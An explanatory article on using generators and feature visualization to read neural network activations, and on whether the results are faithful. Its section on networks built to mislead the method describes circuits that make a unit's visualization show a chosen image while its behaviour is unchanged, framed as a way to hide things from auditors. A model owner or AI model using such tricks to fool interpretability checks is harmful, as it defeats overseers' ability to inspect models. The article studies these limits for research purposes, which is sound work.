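# Using a model's own generator to visualize its internal states, and whether the result is faithful

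## What it means to read an internal state through a generator

A neural network turns input into output through long lists of numbers that people can't interpret by looking at them. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent. In one family of methods, they pass an internal state of the network into a generator, a system that produces images or text, and examine the output. The generator may be an image model, a language model, or the network being studied. This approach is appealing because the output is easy to read. But generators produce fluent output from almost any input, so a sharp picture or a confident sentence may reflect what the generator tends to produce anyway.

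*The Elephant in the Question* (Braun, Rohrbach and Cavallaro, 2026) asked four models that both write text and generate images: *On which continent does the biggest land animal live?* All four answered "Africa" without writing the word "elephant". A person would probably first work out that the animal is the elephant, then recall where elephants live. The models may have done the same, or they may have gone straight from "biggest land animal" to "Africa", if the two phrases appeared together often enough in their training text. Both routes give the same answer, so finding out which one a model took requires examining its internal states.

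### Activations, layers and the logit lens

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. ("Colosseum" takes four tokens in one version of Meta's Llama, according to *PatchLens* (2026).) The model maps each token to a vector, then updates that vector at each layer. The vector at a given layer and token position is called an activation, or hidden state, and the model it comes from is called the target model.

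*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the activations at one position, layer after layer, as the residual stream. Each component reads the current vector, computes something and adds the result back in rather than overwriting it, so the stream works as a shared channel between components, as *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) puts it. Attention, which moves information between positions, lets the state at "animal" pick up "biggest" and "land" from earlier in the question. After a few layers, the vector at that position can represent much more than the word "animal", and might represent an elephant.

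At the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by the unembedding matrix *W* to get one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities for the next token. The logit lens, a technique from 2020, applies the same step to the vector *h* from a middle layer, computing softmax(*W h*). *What do your logits know?* (2026) explains that the result is the prediction the model would make if no later layer added anything. Layers can encode the same thing differently, so a refinement called the tuned lens first fits a matrix and an offset for each layer.

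One could therefore check whether "elephant" ranks high at the token "animal". In Braun and colleagues' tests, the logit lens mostly missed the unnamed object at the word and layer where the models' own pictures often showed it. A plausible reason is that the lens detects words the model is about to write, and "elephant" is not one of them. Even this simple method also returns a top-ranked word for any vector, including a random one.

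### Who does the decoding

Whatever turns an activation into an image or text is the decoder, and the methods differ mostly in where they get it.

Gradient search does not use a generator in the ordinary sense. Researchers pick a neuron, start from random noise, and use the target model to compute how each pixel affects the neuron's activation. They then adjust the pixels repeatedly until the neuron responds strongly. Extra constraints keep the image recognizable.

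Other researchers pass the activation to a separately trained generator with its own weights. For example, Diffusion Lens, the closest predecessor Braun and colleagues name for their method, passes intermediate states of a text encoder to an image model.

A target model that can generate text or images can also decode its own internal states, with no further training. The method is patching, which means replacing an activation in one run of a model with an activation from another run. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) takes a hidden state from one text and patches it into a different prompt, such as "Tell me facts about X", at the position of X. The model then completes the prompt as if it had computed that state at X itself. The logit lens fits the same scheme, since it patches a state directly into the last layer. Braun and colleagues applied the method to images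 by patching the state at "animal" into the prompt "a photo of a thing", in place of "thing", and having the model generate an image.

Some methods go further and train a copy of the target to read activations. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua et al., 2025) fine-tunes a copy to answer questions about activations injected into its prompt, and treats Patchscopes as the same setup without the training. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) starts from two copies, a verbalizer that describes an activation in words and a reconstructor that tries to rebuild the activation from the description.

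Finally, a researcher can ask the model about itself. In the best-known version, the researcher adds a vector for some concept to the model's activations and asks the model, in ordinary conversation, whether it notices anything. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that off-the-shelf models can sometimes name the concept.

Only some of these decoders are the model's "own" generator in the strict sense of using the same, unchanged weights. Patching into the model's own prompt and asking the model a question both qualify. Gradient search uses the target's weights but generates nothing with them. A fine-tuned copy starts from the target's weights, but training gives it tendencies that the target never had. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained their verbalizer on summaries by another model, Claude Opus 4.5, which were written in short paragraphs with bold topic headings. The verbalizer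 still wrote in that style at the end of its later training, and the style surely did not come from the activations. Even the strict cases are not entirely clear-cut, because two of the four models in the elephant experiment draw with different weights from those that read the question.

### Evidence and prior

A decoder's prior is what it would tend to produce without information from the activation. To see how the prior mixes with what the activation contributes, take two candidate answers and compare their log-odds, the logarithm of how many times likelier one is than the other:

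log-odds with the activation = log-odds without it + evidence from the activation

The prior is the log-odds without the activation, and the evidence is the shift the activation causes. For an ideal Bayesian reasoner, that shift would exactly match how strongly the observation supports one option over the other. A real decoder's shift may not, so the equation only separates the log-odds into two parts. This is still useful because we can measure both parts in a language model, where the log-odds between two next tokens is the difference between their logits.

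In *Faithful-Patchscopes*, Gong, Yang and colleagues (2026) give an example of the model's prior overriding the patched state. Their source text mentions a purple broccoli. They patch the hidden state at "broccoli" into a prompt that asks whether the thing is green or purple, and the model writes "green". To measure the prior, they run the same prompt with the plain word "broccoli" in place of the patched state. "Purple" scores higher with the patched state than with the plain word, so the activation did carry evidence for purple, but not enough to change the answer.

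Suppose the prior log-odds for purple over green are −3, or about 20 to 1 in favor of green, and the activation adds +2. The total is −1, so the decoder still writes "green", but the odds have fallen to less than 3 to 1. A reader who sees only the word "green" would wrongly conclude that the state held nothing about purple.

Gong and colleagues correct for this by taking (1 + α) times the patched logits and subtracting α times the unpatched ones, where α is a number they set. Substituting the decomposition gives log-odds of

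prior + (1 + α) × evidence

so the prior stays in at full strength and the correction works by amplifying the evidence. With α = 1 the invented case comes to −3 + 4 = +1, and the answer flips to purple. Where the activation carries no evidence either way, there is nothing to amplify and the prior decides as before.

What counts as prior also depends on what the comparison prompt contains. Removing the word "broccoli" from the prompt above would presumably weaken the preference for green. Some of what had counted as prior would then count as evidence, even though the activation supplies the vegetable and the decoder supplies its usual colour. The elephant example has a worse version of this problem. An activation might supply no more than "biggest land animal", and the decoder, which was trained on plenty of text about animals, might supply the elephant.

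A model decoding its own states has the same problem, as the broccoli example shows, since the source and the decoder there were the same model. The association of broccoli with green is in the weights, and the layers after the patch apply those weights to whatever vector arrives. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that in their own method the computation after the patch can add information, so a correct answer does not prove that the patched vector held all the information in it.

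Shared weights give the generator and the target a common format. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) compared two decoders trained to read activations from a Llama model. The one built from Llama scored 0.79 on questions about countries' currencies, and the one built from Ministral, another company's model, scored 0.00. Even a copy of the target needs the vector in a form it can process. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues inserted activations from a late-middle layer at the point where the copy normally receives its input tokens, and the untrained copy wrote nonsense.

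Sharing weights also makes the prior's influence harder to detect. When the decoder and the target have learned the same facts, a correct answer from the decoder's weights looks the same as one from the activation.

### Four things "faithful" can mean

Researchers call a decoder's output faithful when its content comes from the activation and is true of it, but in practice the word covers at least four claims: that the output depends on the activation, that its content is true of the activation, that it gives information beyond the input text, and that the model uses that content in its computation. Each of the first three can be true even if the next is false.

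Dependence is the easiest to get. A decoder that swapped elephants and hippopotamuses, drawing one whenever the state stood for the other, would produce pictures that followed the activation perfectly and were always wrong. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) reports a similar case in synthetic experiments, where a verbalizer and a reconstructor trained together settled on false wording that the reconstructor still relied on.

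A true description may add nothing. If the decoder renders the state at "animal" as "a question about the biggest land animal", it is right, but anyone who had read the question already knew that. Li and colleagues ask for privileged information, which one can get by inspecting a model's internal states but not from outside, for instance by prompting it. A picture of an elephant shows something the question never names, but a reader could infer it from the question and common knowledge. Any privileged information in the picture lies in the fact that this particular model represented an elephant at this token and layer, which the text cannot show.

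Even if the state at "animal" does hold an elephant, the model could still have reached "Africa" by the direct route, with the elephant as a by-product that no later layer reads. *PatchLens* likewise distinguishes reading an activation, which shows what a model represents, from changing it, which shows what the model uses. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports a practical example of this gap, in which mechanistic methods could not correct language models' errors despite near-perfect internal representations.

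The four claims don't strictly build on one another. For example, "biggest land animal" adds nothing to the text, yet the model must use it somehow to answer at all. Researchers also don't agree on which claim they are testing. Dingeto judges each statement in a description by whether it is true of the activation and whether the reconstruction depends on it, and explicitly leaves out the model's later computation. Gong and colleagues count how often the decoder picks the attribute that the source text gave. A method can do well on one of these measures and badly on another without contradiction.

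### The controls

The simplest control is to run the decoder without the activation and leave everything else unchanged. Gong and colleagues' unpatched prompt is one version. Braun and colleagues write the word "animal" into the drawing request as ordinary text. If that text alone produced elephants, we could not attribute them to the hidden state. The control measures the prior directly, but only for that one prompt.

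Researchers can also feed the decoder a mismatched activation, taken from a different example, and score the output against the original. The score they get is a shuffled baseline. It exposes output so vague that it fits anything, such as "a question about an animal". Dingeto builds such a baseline into the scale itself:

score = (similarity − floor) / (1 − floor)

where the floor is the average similarity between rebuilt activations and mismatched ones, so that 0 means chance and 1 means a perfect match. How demanding the test is depends on the mismatch. A state from a cake recipe is easy to tell from the elephant's. A state from a question about a walrus, also large and also tusked, is much harder. Nor does a good reconstruction score vouch for each statement in a description, because the score compares vectors rather than claims, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*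 (2026) points out.

Testing whether these methods add information requires a control that uses only the input text. Li and colleagues gave a model the original text and the question about it, with no activations, and on average it did as well as or better than the methods that read activations. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) explains why this is worrying. A decoder may rebuild the surrounding text from the activation and then answer from the rebuilt text, which the paper calls text inversion. In the elephant example, the decoder would recover "biggest land animal" and solve the riddle itself. A tie with the text-only control does not prove that this happened, but it does mean that the test cannot distinguish text inversion from reading the answer in the activation.

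A probe gives a second reading of the same activation. It is a small classifier, usually linear, trained to detect one property. It takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector and converts the sum to a probability, such as the probability that the vector represents an elephant. A probe has not learned a prose style or a stock of familiar images, so prior expectations shape its output far less than a generator's. It can still respond to something that merely accompanies elephants in its training examples, such as the word "trunk". It also needs labelled examples and a property chosen in advance, which is one reason Ghandeharioun and colleagues wanted a free-text decoder. If a probe finds nothing, that is only weak evidence that the content is absent, because the content may be there in a form that a weighted sum cannot detect. Braun and colleagues give the same warning about their pictures.

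Only an intervention can test whether the model uses what a state encodes. Researchers can intervene by patching a state into the model's actual task and measuring the effect on the answer, which is how *MicroLens* (2026) defines activation patching. This use of patching is older than patching a state into a description prompt, which only decodes the state. For example, researchers could take the state at "animal" from a question about the biggest marsupial, patch it into the elephant question, and see whether the answer changes from "Africa" to "Australia". If it did, the state would matter to the answer, but the swap replaces the whole vector, so it could not show that the information about the animal caused the change.

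Steering is a narrower test, in which researchers add a chosen vector to the activation and check whether behaviour changes as predicted. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took a description of an activation from Claude Opus 4.6, recorded while the model was about to complete a couplet with the word "rabbit". They rewrote the description to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference between the two to the model's state. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time. Adding a large enough vector in any direction can disturb a model's output, so such a result is stronger evidence when compared with the effect of a random vector. They made that comparison in a second steering experiment.

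## Images optimized to excite a neuron

Activation maximization uses gradient search to make an image that excites a neuron as strongly as possible. Dumitru Erhan and colleagues introduced it in 2009, and most later work applies it to image classifiers, networks that score a photograph for each of many classes, such as "candle" or "lipstick". The method searches all possible images rather than decoding the activation produced by one input, so the result is a claim about what the neuron responds to in general.

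The number being maximized can be the activation of a single neuron, the average activation over a channel (a set of neurons that apply the same filter at different places in the image), or the logit for a class. Researchers call any of these a "unit". Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), whose article *Feature Visualization* set the standard method, mostly used channels. For classes, they got better pictures from logits than from softmax probabilities, perhaps because the easiest way to raise one class's probability is often to make the other classes less likely.

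### Gradient ascent and its static

Write *f*(*x*) for the unit's activation on image *x*. The goal is the image with the highest *f*(*x*). As *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) explains, the problem is generally non-convex, which means that it can have many separate peaks, so researchers settle for a nearby one. Starting from random noise, they update all the colour values at once, over and over:

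*x* ← *x* + η ∂*f*/∂*x*

Here ∂*f*/∂*x* is the gradient, the effect of each value on the activation, and η sets the step size. The network's weights stay fixed, and only the image changes.

In this bare form, the procedure produces an image close to television static, and the unit responds to it strongly. A likely reason is that the image has so many values to adjust, about 150,000 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Small shifts in each value can together raise the activation a lot, and nothing in the objective makes neighbouring pixels change together as they would in a photograph. Adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a classifier mislabel them, exploit much the same weakness. Olah and colleagues also point to layers that skip or pool pixels, which leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient, though they say they don't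 fully understand the effect.

In one sense the static is the most faithful picture, since only the network and the random starting point shaped it. But it is unlike any input the network receives in use, and people can't interpret it.

### Priors chosen by hand

Researchers therefore add a regularizer, which steers the search toward images that look more natural. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, give the general form as maximizing

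*f*(*x*) − λ*R*(*x*)

where *R* is large for unnatural images and λ sets how much that counts.

Some regularizers suppress fine detail, either by penalizing differences between neighbouring pixels or by blurring the image at each step. This removes static, but it also weakens real edges. Others shift, rotate or rescale the image at random before each step, which discourages patterns that excite the neuron only at one exact alignment. Olah and colleagues shifted by up to 16 pixels, rotated by up to 5 degrees and rescaled by up to 5%, over 2,560 steps. They also ran the ascent on the image's Fourier components, the waves of different widths that add up to the picture, scaled so that coarse and fine waves had equal energy. This made the pictures look much better, but the researchers could not tell whether it only speeds up the search or also changes which peak the search reaches.

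Together, these settings form a prior that a person has chosen. In the formula above, λ*R*(*x*) behaves like the negative logarithm of a prior probability for the image, and *f*(*x*) takes the place of the evidence. The purple broccoli example involved a similar sum, but here *f*(*x*) is an activation, not a log-probability, so there is no correct value of λ, and researchers usually pick whatever gives good pictures.

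Fel and colleagues found that regularized images excite a unit much less than other images can. On FlexiViT, a recent classifier, the method from *Feature Visualization* produced images with an average class logit of 3.22. Removing the random transformations raised the logit to 12.4 but moved the images further from real photographs (from 259 to 312.5 on FID, a standard measure of that distance).

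Even a clear picture can suggest the wrong feature. Olah and colleagues optimized an image to excite one channel and got eyes and downward curves, like the top of a dog's head. They then optimized several images together, adding a reward for differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, but they shared a fur texture. Photographs that excited the channel broadly fit this pattern, including one of a spoon with a fur-like colour and texture. However, rewarding differences can also put unrelated features into the images, including eyes.

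### Searching inside a generator

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, replaced the hand-made rules with a trained image generator *G*. It takes a list of numbers, called a code, and returns a picture. Its training task was to rebuild photographs from the activations of one layer of CaffeNet, an early classifier, well enough that another network could not tell the results from real photographs. The set of possible codes is the generator's latent space, and the search takes place there. Instead of an image, the researchers look for the code *y* that maximizes

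*f*(*G*(*y*)) − λ‖*y*‖

The gradient runs from the unit back through the classifier to the image, then through the generator *G* to the code. Both networks stay fixed. The search can reach only images that *G* can produce, which rules out most noise.

The images looked almost real, and Nguyen and colleagues chose their settings to make them look that way. They found no correlation between how strongly an image excited its neuron and how recognizable it was.

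A stronger prior makes the images easier to read but harder to attribute to the network being studied. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that if the image for a "lawn mower" neuron contains grass, we can be more confident that the neuron responds to grass. But the generator also learned from photographs, where lawn mowers usually stand on grass, so it might well draw grass under a mower whether or not the neuron responds to it. Olah and colleagues warn of this problem with learned priors in general, and Fel and colleagues consider it impossible to separate the prior's contribution from the network's.

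Nguyen and colleagues ran a control. They trained three new classifiers, each on 1,000 ordinary classes and 1,000 classes of altered images. They altered the images by shuffling their quarters for the first classifier, swapping their colour channels for the second, and blurring them for the third. They visualized all three classifiers with the same generator. The images for ordinary-class neurons showed whole, sharp objects in natural colours, while those for altered-class neurons showed cut-up, miscoloured or washed-out ones. The generator would not be expected to produce these alterations by itself, so layout, colour and sharpness must depend at least partly on the classifier.

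The control doesn't show whether the grass comes from the classifier or the generator, because it tested features that the generator would be unlikely to add on its own. Testing a feature that the generator would be likely to add would require something like a classifier trained on mowers photographed indoors, to see whether the grass disappears.

Image quality was highest when the target network was CaffeNet, whose activations the generator had learned to invert, and lower for two classifiers with different designs. A poor image may therefore reflect a mismatch between the generator and the target, or the target's greater depth, which could weaken the gradient.

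### Whether the pictures help people

If a picture shows what a unit responds to, someone who has seen it should be able to predict the unit's behaviour. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested this on Inception V1, the classifier used in *Feature Visualization*. Participants saw reference images that excited a channel very strongly and others that excited it very little. They then chose which of two new photographs would excite it more, with the two taken from opposite ends of the channel's activation range to make the task as easy as possible.

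The ten participants in the first experiment chose correctly 82% of the time when the references were optimized images and 92% of the time when they were ordinary photographs, where guessing would give 50%. Their correct answers were also almost four seconds faster with photographs. A second experiment with 23 participants found a wider gap, 72% against 91%. People who knew these networks did no better than people who didn't, and results were similar for random channels and channels that researchers had chosen as especially interpretable.

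Photographs may make better references simply because the test images are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues argue that this is still the right test because people mostly want to explain how a network handles natural images. That seems correct for most uses, although the result is weaker evidence about how a network would treat unusual inputs.

Optimized images are supposed to be especially useful for showing what causes a unit to activate. In photographs, dog eyes nearly always come with dog faces, so photographs alone may not show which of the two excites a unit. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took photographs that strongly excited a unit, made two copies of each, and covered part of each copy with a plain square in the average colour of the pixels beneath it. In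 one copy they placed the square where it lowered the activation most, and in the other where it lowered it least. Participants had to say which copy excited the unit more.

The study recruited 323 people online and gave separate groups different references. People who saw optimized images were right 67% of the time. Those who saw photographs, partly blurred photographs, or a mixture of photographs and optimized images were right 66% to 67% of the time, and those who saw no references were right 60% of the time. Simply choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered, without using any references, was right about 63% of the time. The optimized images therefore helped a little, but no more than photographs.

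Neither experiment can show whether the picture matches the unit, because both measure the picture together with how a person reads it. A person may misread an accurate picture, or may guess well from a picture even though half of it came from the prior.

### Networks built to mislead the method

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) examined, without human readers, whether a unit's picture has to match its behaviour. They call a visualization method unreliable if someone can change a unit's picture without changing what the unit does on relevant test images. They then built networks in which this happens.

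Take two units in the last layer of Inception V1, one for feathers and one for donuts. The aim is a new unit A that responds to feathers in photographs but whose optimized image shows a donut. Geirhos and colleagues first trained a small detector that outputs *z* = 1 for a photograph and *z* = 0 for an image from any stage of an optimization run. Optimized images look so different from photographs that the detector was right 99.49% of the time. They then wired up three simple units, where *k* is a constant larger than any activation involved:

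B = max(0, donut − *kz*)

C = max(0, feather + *kz* − *k*)

A = B + C

Suppose *k* is 100, the donut unit's activation is 3 and the feather unit's is 8. On a photograph, *z* is 1, so B is max(0, −97) = 0, C is 8, and A is 8, the same as the feather unit. During an optimization run, *z* is 0, so B is 3, C is max(0, −92) = 0, and A is 3, the same as the donut unit. Gradient ascent on A therefore moves the image toward a donut, and the feather unit does not affect it.

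Geirhos and colleagues copied the circuit for every class so that visualizing each class in the last layer produced another class's picture. Rewiring the whole layer lowered the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They also replaced the donut unit with a filter that contained an image of their choice. The resulting unit responded normally to photographs, but its visualization was the Mona Lisa.

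Their other technique needs no detector, because optimized images usually excite a unit far more than any photograph does. In one layer of another classifier, ResNet-50, they added filters with a threshold so high that photographs never activated them. Once an optimized image passed the threshold, the added filters dominated the gradient. Optimizing an image for any of the layer's 512 units then produced nearly the same picture, and the classifier's accuracy did not change.

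Nobody tampers with most networks, and Geirhos and colleagues accept that their scenario may rarely be plausible. They also accept that an auditor who knew of a specific trick could easily detect it. The circuits matter most when a model's owner has something to hide, for example from a regulator who relies on such pictures. For an ordinary network, they show only that the picture can fail to match the behaviour. Still, both tricks exploit differences that also exist in ordinary networks, whose optimized images look unlike photographs and excite units unusually strongly.

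### Ordinary networks and the limits of a maximum

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether something similar happens without tampering by comparing how an unmodified Inception V1 processes photographs and optimized images. They used units in the last layer because each one stands for a known class. If the optimized image for "cat" shows what makes the network recognize cats, it should produce activations in the earlier layers that resemble those from photographs of cats.

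They measured resemblance by rank correlation, which checks whether the same neurons are relatively active for both images. They scaled the scores so that 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. Optimized images scored close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network, so an optimized cat resembled photographs of cats there about as little as photographs of pizza do. The similarity rose only in the last third.

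To check whether any unusual image would score badly, the researchers recomputed the scale with photographs from two other collections, one containing only kinds of object the network had never been trained to classify. Through most of the network, photographs of the same kind still resembled each other far more than optimized images resembled photographs of their class, so ordinary unfamiliarity does not explain the gap.

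Layout might explain part of the result, because the correlation compares activations location by location. Photographs tend to have the main object near the centre, while optimized images often repeat a pattern across the whole frame. The test also covers only one network and one method. It is still the strongest evidence here against the standard pictures, because it needs neither tampering nor a human judge. The pictures do show something that excites the final unit, but the test weakens the claim that they show how the network gets from a photograph to a class.

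Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on how well anyone can use such images to predict a unit's activation on a new image. Suppose a perfect search found the images that give the unit its highest and lowest activations, along with both values. Guessing halfway between the two values is never wrong by more than half the range. For neural networks in general, no method of predicting from the images guarantees a smaller error.

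Two functions of a single input can both have their minimum at 0.2 and their maximum at 0.8. One stays low until just before 0.8, and the other jumps up just after 0.2. Their visualizations are identical, but at 0.5 the first is at the bottom of its range and the second is at the top. A reader who knows only the extremes can't even tell which end of the range the value at 0.5 is closer to. The result still holds if the reader knows that the function always rises, or that it is built from straight pieces. The reader can fully predict the function only under very strong assumptions, such as that it is a straight line with one input.

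This is a worst-case result, and the participants who scored 82% were clearly not facing the worst case. Geirhos and colleagues see no contradiction. People may guess correctly for some units, but for each of those units, another possible unit has the same picture and would fool them, and they can't tell in advance which kind they have. The theorem doesn't establish how often training produces the misleading kind, which is what matters in practice. Geirhos and colleagues advise using the pictures to form hypotheses rather than confirm them, and always looking at real photographs as well.

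### Tighter constraints

Fel and colleagues developed MACO to try to get readable pictures from a prior much simpler than a generator. A Fourier transform describes each wave in an image by its strength (magnitude) and the position of its crests (phase). People recognize objects mainly from phase. MACO sets all the magnitudes to their average over a large set of photographs and lets gradient ascent change only the phases. The fixed magnitudes rule out static, which needs a lot of energy in the fine waves. The rest of the prior is random cropping and added noise.

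In a test with 174 participants, modelled on the covered-square experiment, people who saw MACO images predicted the responses of units in three classifiers significantly better than people who saw images from the 2017 recipe. The 2017 images gave no significant advantage over seeing no visualizations. The classifiers included a newer type of network than Inception V1, and the 2017 recipe often fails to produce recognizable images for this newer type.

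Fel and colleagues also used a test similar to Geirhos and colleagues', measuring the distance between each image and photographs of its class in the classifier's intermediate layers. On one network, the distance fell from 1,817 with the older recipe to 1,097 with MACO. This is an improvement, but without the corresponding figure for photographs, we can't tell how much of the gap remains.

A natural-looking image can still mislead. Fel and colleagues note that if a unit responds to an unnatural quirk, an accurate image may need magnitudes that MACO doesn't allow. Geirhos and colleagues describe a related way their own test can fail. If every cow in the training data stands on grass, the image generated for a unit that responds only to grass might show a realistic cow in a field. The network would process that image much as it does a photograph, so the image would pass the test, and the reader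 would wrongly conclude that the unit responds to cows.

Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) found in *VITAL* that existing methods still often produce repetitive, unrecognizable images. They guide the search by matching the image's internal features to the distribution in real photographs. This makes the pictures easier to understand on current networks, but it also puts more information from photographs into the prior, which makes controls like the shuffled and recoloured classes more important.

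### Images that match a word

The same search can target a whole activation vector instead of a single unit. In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) applied it to Gemma 3 4B, a Google language model that also accepts images. Its vision component turns an image into a sequence of vectors, one for each patch, which pass through the same layers as the vectors for words. The researchers asked whether an image and a word for the same thing produce similar activations in those layers.

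For a word such as "Jupiter", the researchers recorded the activation at a chosen layer and subtracted the average over 100 other words to isolate what is distinctive about Jupiter. They then optimized an image so that a weighted average of its patch activations pointed in the same direction as this difference. They used no image generator, but still imposed an extensive prior by building the image from components at many resolutions, shifting it at random, adding noise, and giving extra weight to patches near the centre so that a single object would form there.

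Another model, OpenAI's GPT-5, judged the images by naming what each one showed in one word. The researchers tried over 100 concepts at seven of Gemma's 34 layers. At layer 1, GPT-5 recognized more than half of the animals, about 70% of the seasons, half of the activities and 30% of the celebrations. Earlier work had found such alignment only in the middle and late layers. GPT-5 almost never recognized famous people or nationalities.

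These rates come from a version of the question that named the category, such as "animal" or "season". Without that hint, only animals were reliably recognizable. The judge also has a prior, so the hint can help it guess correctly even when the image is uninformative. For example, a judge that guessed evenly among the four seasons would be right a quarter of the time. Scoring each image against the other words in its category would give a shuffled baseline and show how much of each rate comes from guessing.

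The evidence is good for animals named without a hint, because nothing in the hand-made prior contains the shape of any animal and GPT-5 had no part in the optimization. The information must have come from Gemma, though not necessarily from the word's activation. After a single layer, the model has done little with the word "Jupiter" beyond looking up its vector, and that vector probably doesn't contain a picture of a striped planet. But the search runs backwards through the vision component, which has learned to turn pictures of planets into vectors that resemble the word's. So the image shows what the model would match to the word, not a picture stored in the word's activation. This match between images and words is the alignment that Wybitul and colleagues set out to test.

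Many of the images contained written words describing the concept instead of a picture of it, though the researchers have not counted how many. These written words suggest that Gemma links pictures of text to the words themselves from the first layer. They also mean that GPT-5 could recognize some images by reading them.

In the middle layers, recognition fell almost to zero. The researchers have not established why, but they suspect the objective suits those layers poorly. When they separately compared the words "apple" and "orange" with real photographs and random noise, both words were closer to the noise in roughly the same layers, so searching for the closest match might lead away from recognizable pictures. Another model, InternVL 3 8B, did not show this drop. Wybitul and colleagues treat their recognition rates as a lower bound, because an unrecognized image may mean only that the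 search failed.

Each of these searches produces one image, which isn't enough to tell which details the activation requires and which could have been different. Generators conditioned on a whole representation can produce many images for the same activation, so researchers can compare their details.

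## Generating many inputs that share one representation

A network discards part of its input, so many different images can produce nearly the same activation. In *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About*, Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021) trained an image generator called RCDM (representation-conditioned diffusion model) to sample such images. The representation is an activation vector from near the end of an image network that stands for the whole picture. They attribute what stays constant across samples to the representation and what varies to the generator. For example, if every sample shows a dog facing left, but on a lawn in one and a carpet in the next, the representation probably holds the dog's pose but not the background.

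### Conditioning a diffusion model

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. In training, researchers add random noise to photographs in many small steps, and the model learns to predict the noise at each step. With no other input, the model generates varied images that resemble its training photographs.

Bordes and colleagues gave the generator a second input, the representation *h* = *f*(*x*) of each training photograph *x*, where *f* is the network under study. They trained the generator to remove noise from *x* with *h* available. Because *h* makes the noise easier to predict, the generator learns to use it. A learned layer compresses the 2,048 numbers in *h* to 512, which adjust the signals in every block of the generator. The network *f* stays fixed, and each kind of representation needs its own generator.

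To sample, the researchers keep *h* fixed and change the starting noise. Ideally, the samples follow

p(*x* | *h*) ∝ p(*x*) if *f*(*x*) = *h*, and 0 otherwise

where p(*x*) is the distribution of the training photographs. An ideal sample is thus a typical photograph that happens to have the right representation. Searching by gradient for an image with *f*(*x*) = *h* leaves out p(*x*), so the search usually ends at an unnatural image.

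### What the samples showed

Bordes and colleagues mainly studied self-supervised networks, which learn without labels. A common method is to alter a photograph in two ways, for example by cropping it or changing its colours, and train the network to give both versions similar vectors. During training, the network has a large backbone with a small projector on top. The training objective applies to the projector's output, but people usually discard the projector afterwards and use the backbone's output.

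Samples from the backbone's representation nearly reproduced the original photograph, including the animal's pose and size. When the researchers zoomed in on the input, turned it grey or changed its colours, the samples changed to match, even though the network's training rewards ignoring colour and scale. Samples from the projector's representation varied far more. They still followed the object's scale but mostly lost the background colour and whether the input was grey. Consistent with this, linear probes in a separate test classified images about 10 percentage points more accurately from the backbone than from the projector.

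Samples from networks trained on labels had more varied backgrounds and styles of object than samples from self-supervised networks. After a barely visible adversarial change to a photograph of a dog, samples from the label-trained network showed lions, while those from the self-supervised networks showed dogs until the change became obvious.

The samples can also help explain why a network fails. Bordes and colleagues trained a self-supervised network on images altered only by cropping. A probe on its representation classified 95% of the training images correctly but only about 20% of new ones. Samples conditioned on a photograph of a guitar had the guitar's colours but not its shape, which suggests that the network had learned little beyond colour and texture.

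### Checking the samples against the network

Anyone with access to *f* can check whether a sample has the right representation. Bordes and colleagues passed their samples back through the network and ranked 50,000 photographs by how close their representations were to each sample's. A rank of 1 means the photograph used for conditioning was the closest. The mean rank was 1.00 for two self-supervised networks, Dino and Barlow Twins, and 1.16 for a third, SimCLR. It was 5.65 for the label-trained network.

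This check directly supports conclusions about what varies. If two images with different backgrounds both have representation *h*, then *h* can't determine the background, regardless of how the generator produced them. But a rank of 1 shows only that the original was the nearest of 50,000 photographs, so the small remaining difference between the representations could still contain information about the background.

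The evidence is weaker for the label-trained network, because some of the variety may come from the generator failing to use information in *h*. Bordes and colleagues suggest another explanation. Training on labels gives images of the same class similar representations, so even a slight error can change which photograph is nearest. This is plausible, but the ranks don't distinguish between the two explanations.

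A generator can fail to show information that a representation contains. Bordes and colleagues took an RCDM trained on ordinary photographs and gave it the representations of segmentation maps of street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset, in which a flat colour marks each kind of object. The samples resembled the maps poorly. They then trained a second RCDM on such maps, without changing the network under study. Its samples almost matched the originals, so the representations already contained the information missing from the first samples.

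### When the generator supplies the constant feature

Passing samples back through the network does not tell us why a feature stays constant. Suppose 95% of a generator's unconditioned samples have grass in the background, and *h* holds nothing about backgrounds. Each conditioned sample then shows grass with probability 0.95, and the chance that seven samples all show it is

0.95⁷ ≈ 0.70

If *h* determines the grass, all seven samples will show it. If it doesn't, there is still a 0.70 chance that all seven will, so seeing grass in all seven is only 1/0.70 ≈ 1.4 times likelier if it does. This result should raise a 50% prior probability that *h* determines the grass to about 59%. For a background that appears in 10% of unconditioned samples, the same result would be ten million times likelier if *h* determined it.

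Drawing more samples helps only slowly, since it takes 59 before the chance of seeing nothing but grass falls below 5%. More samples may not help at all if *h* encodes "cow" but no background, and nearly every cow in the training photographs stands on grass. The relevant base rate is then the rate of grass among photographs of cows, which unconditioned samples don't measure.

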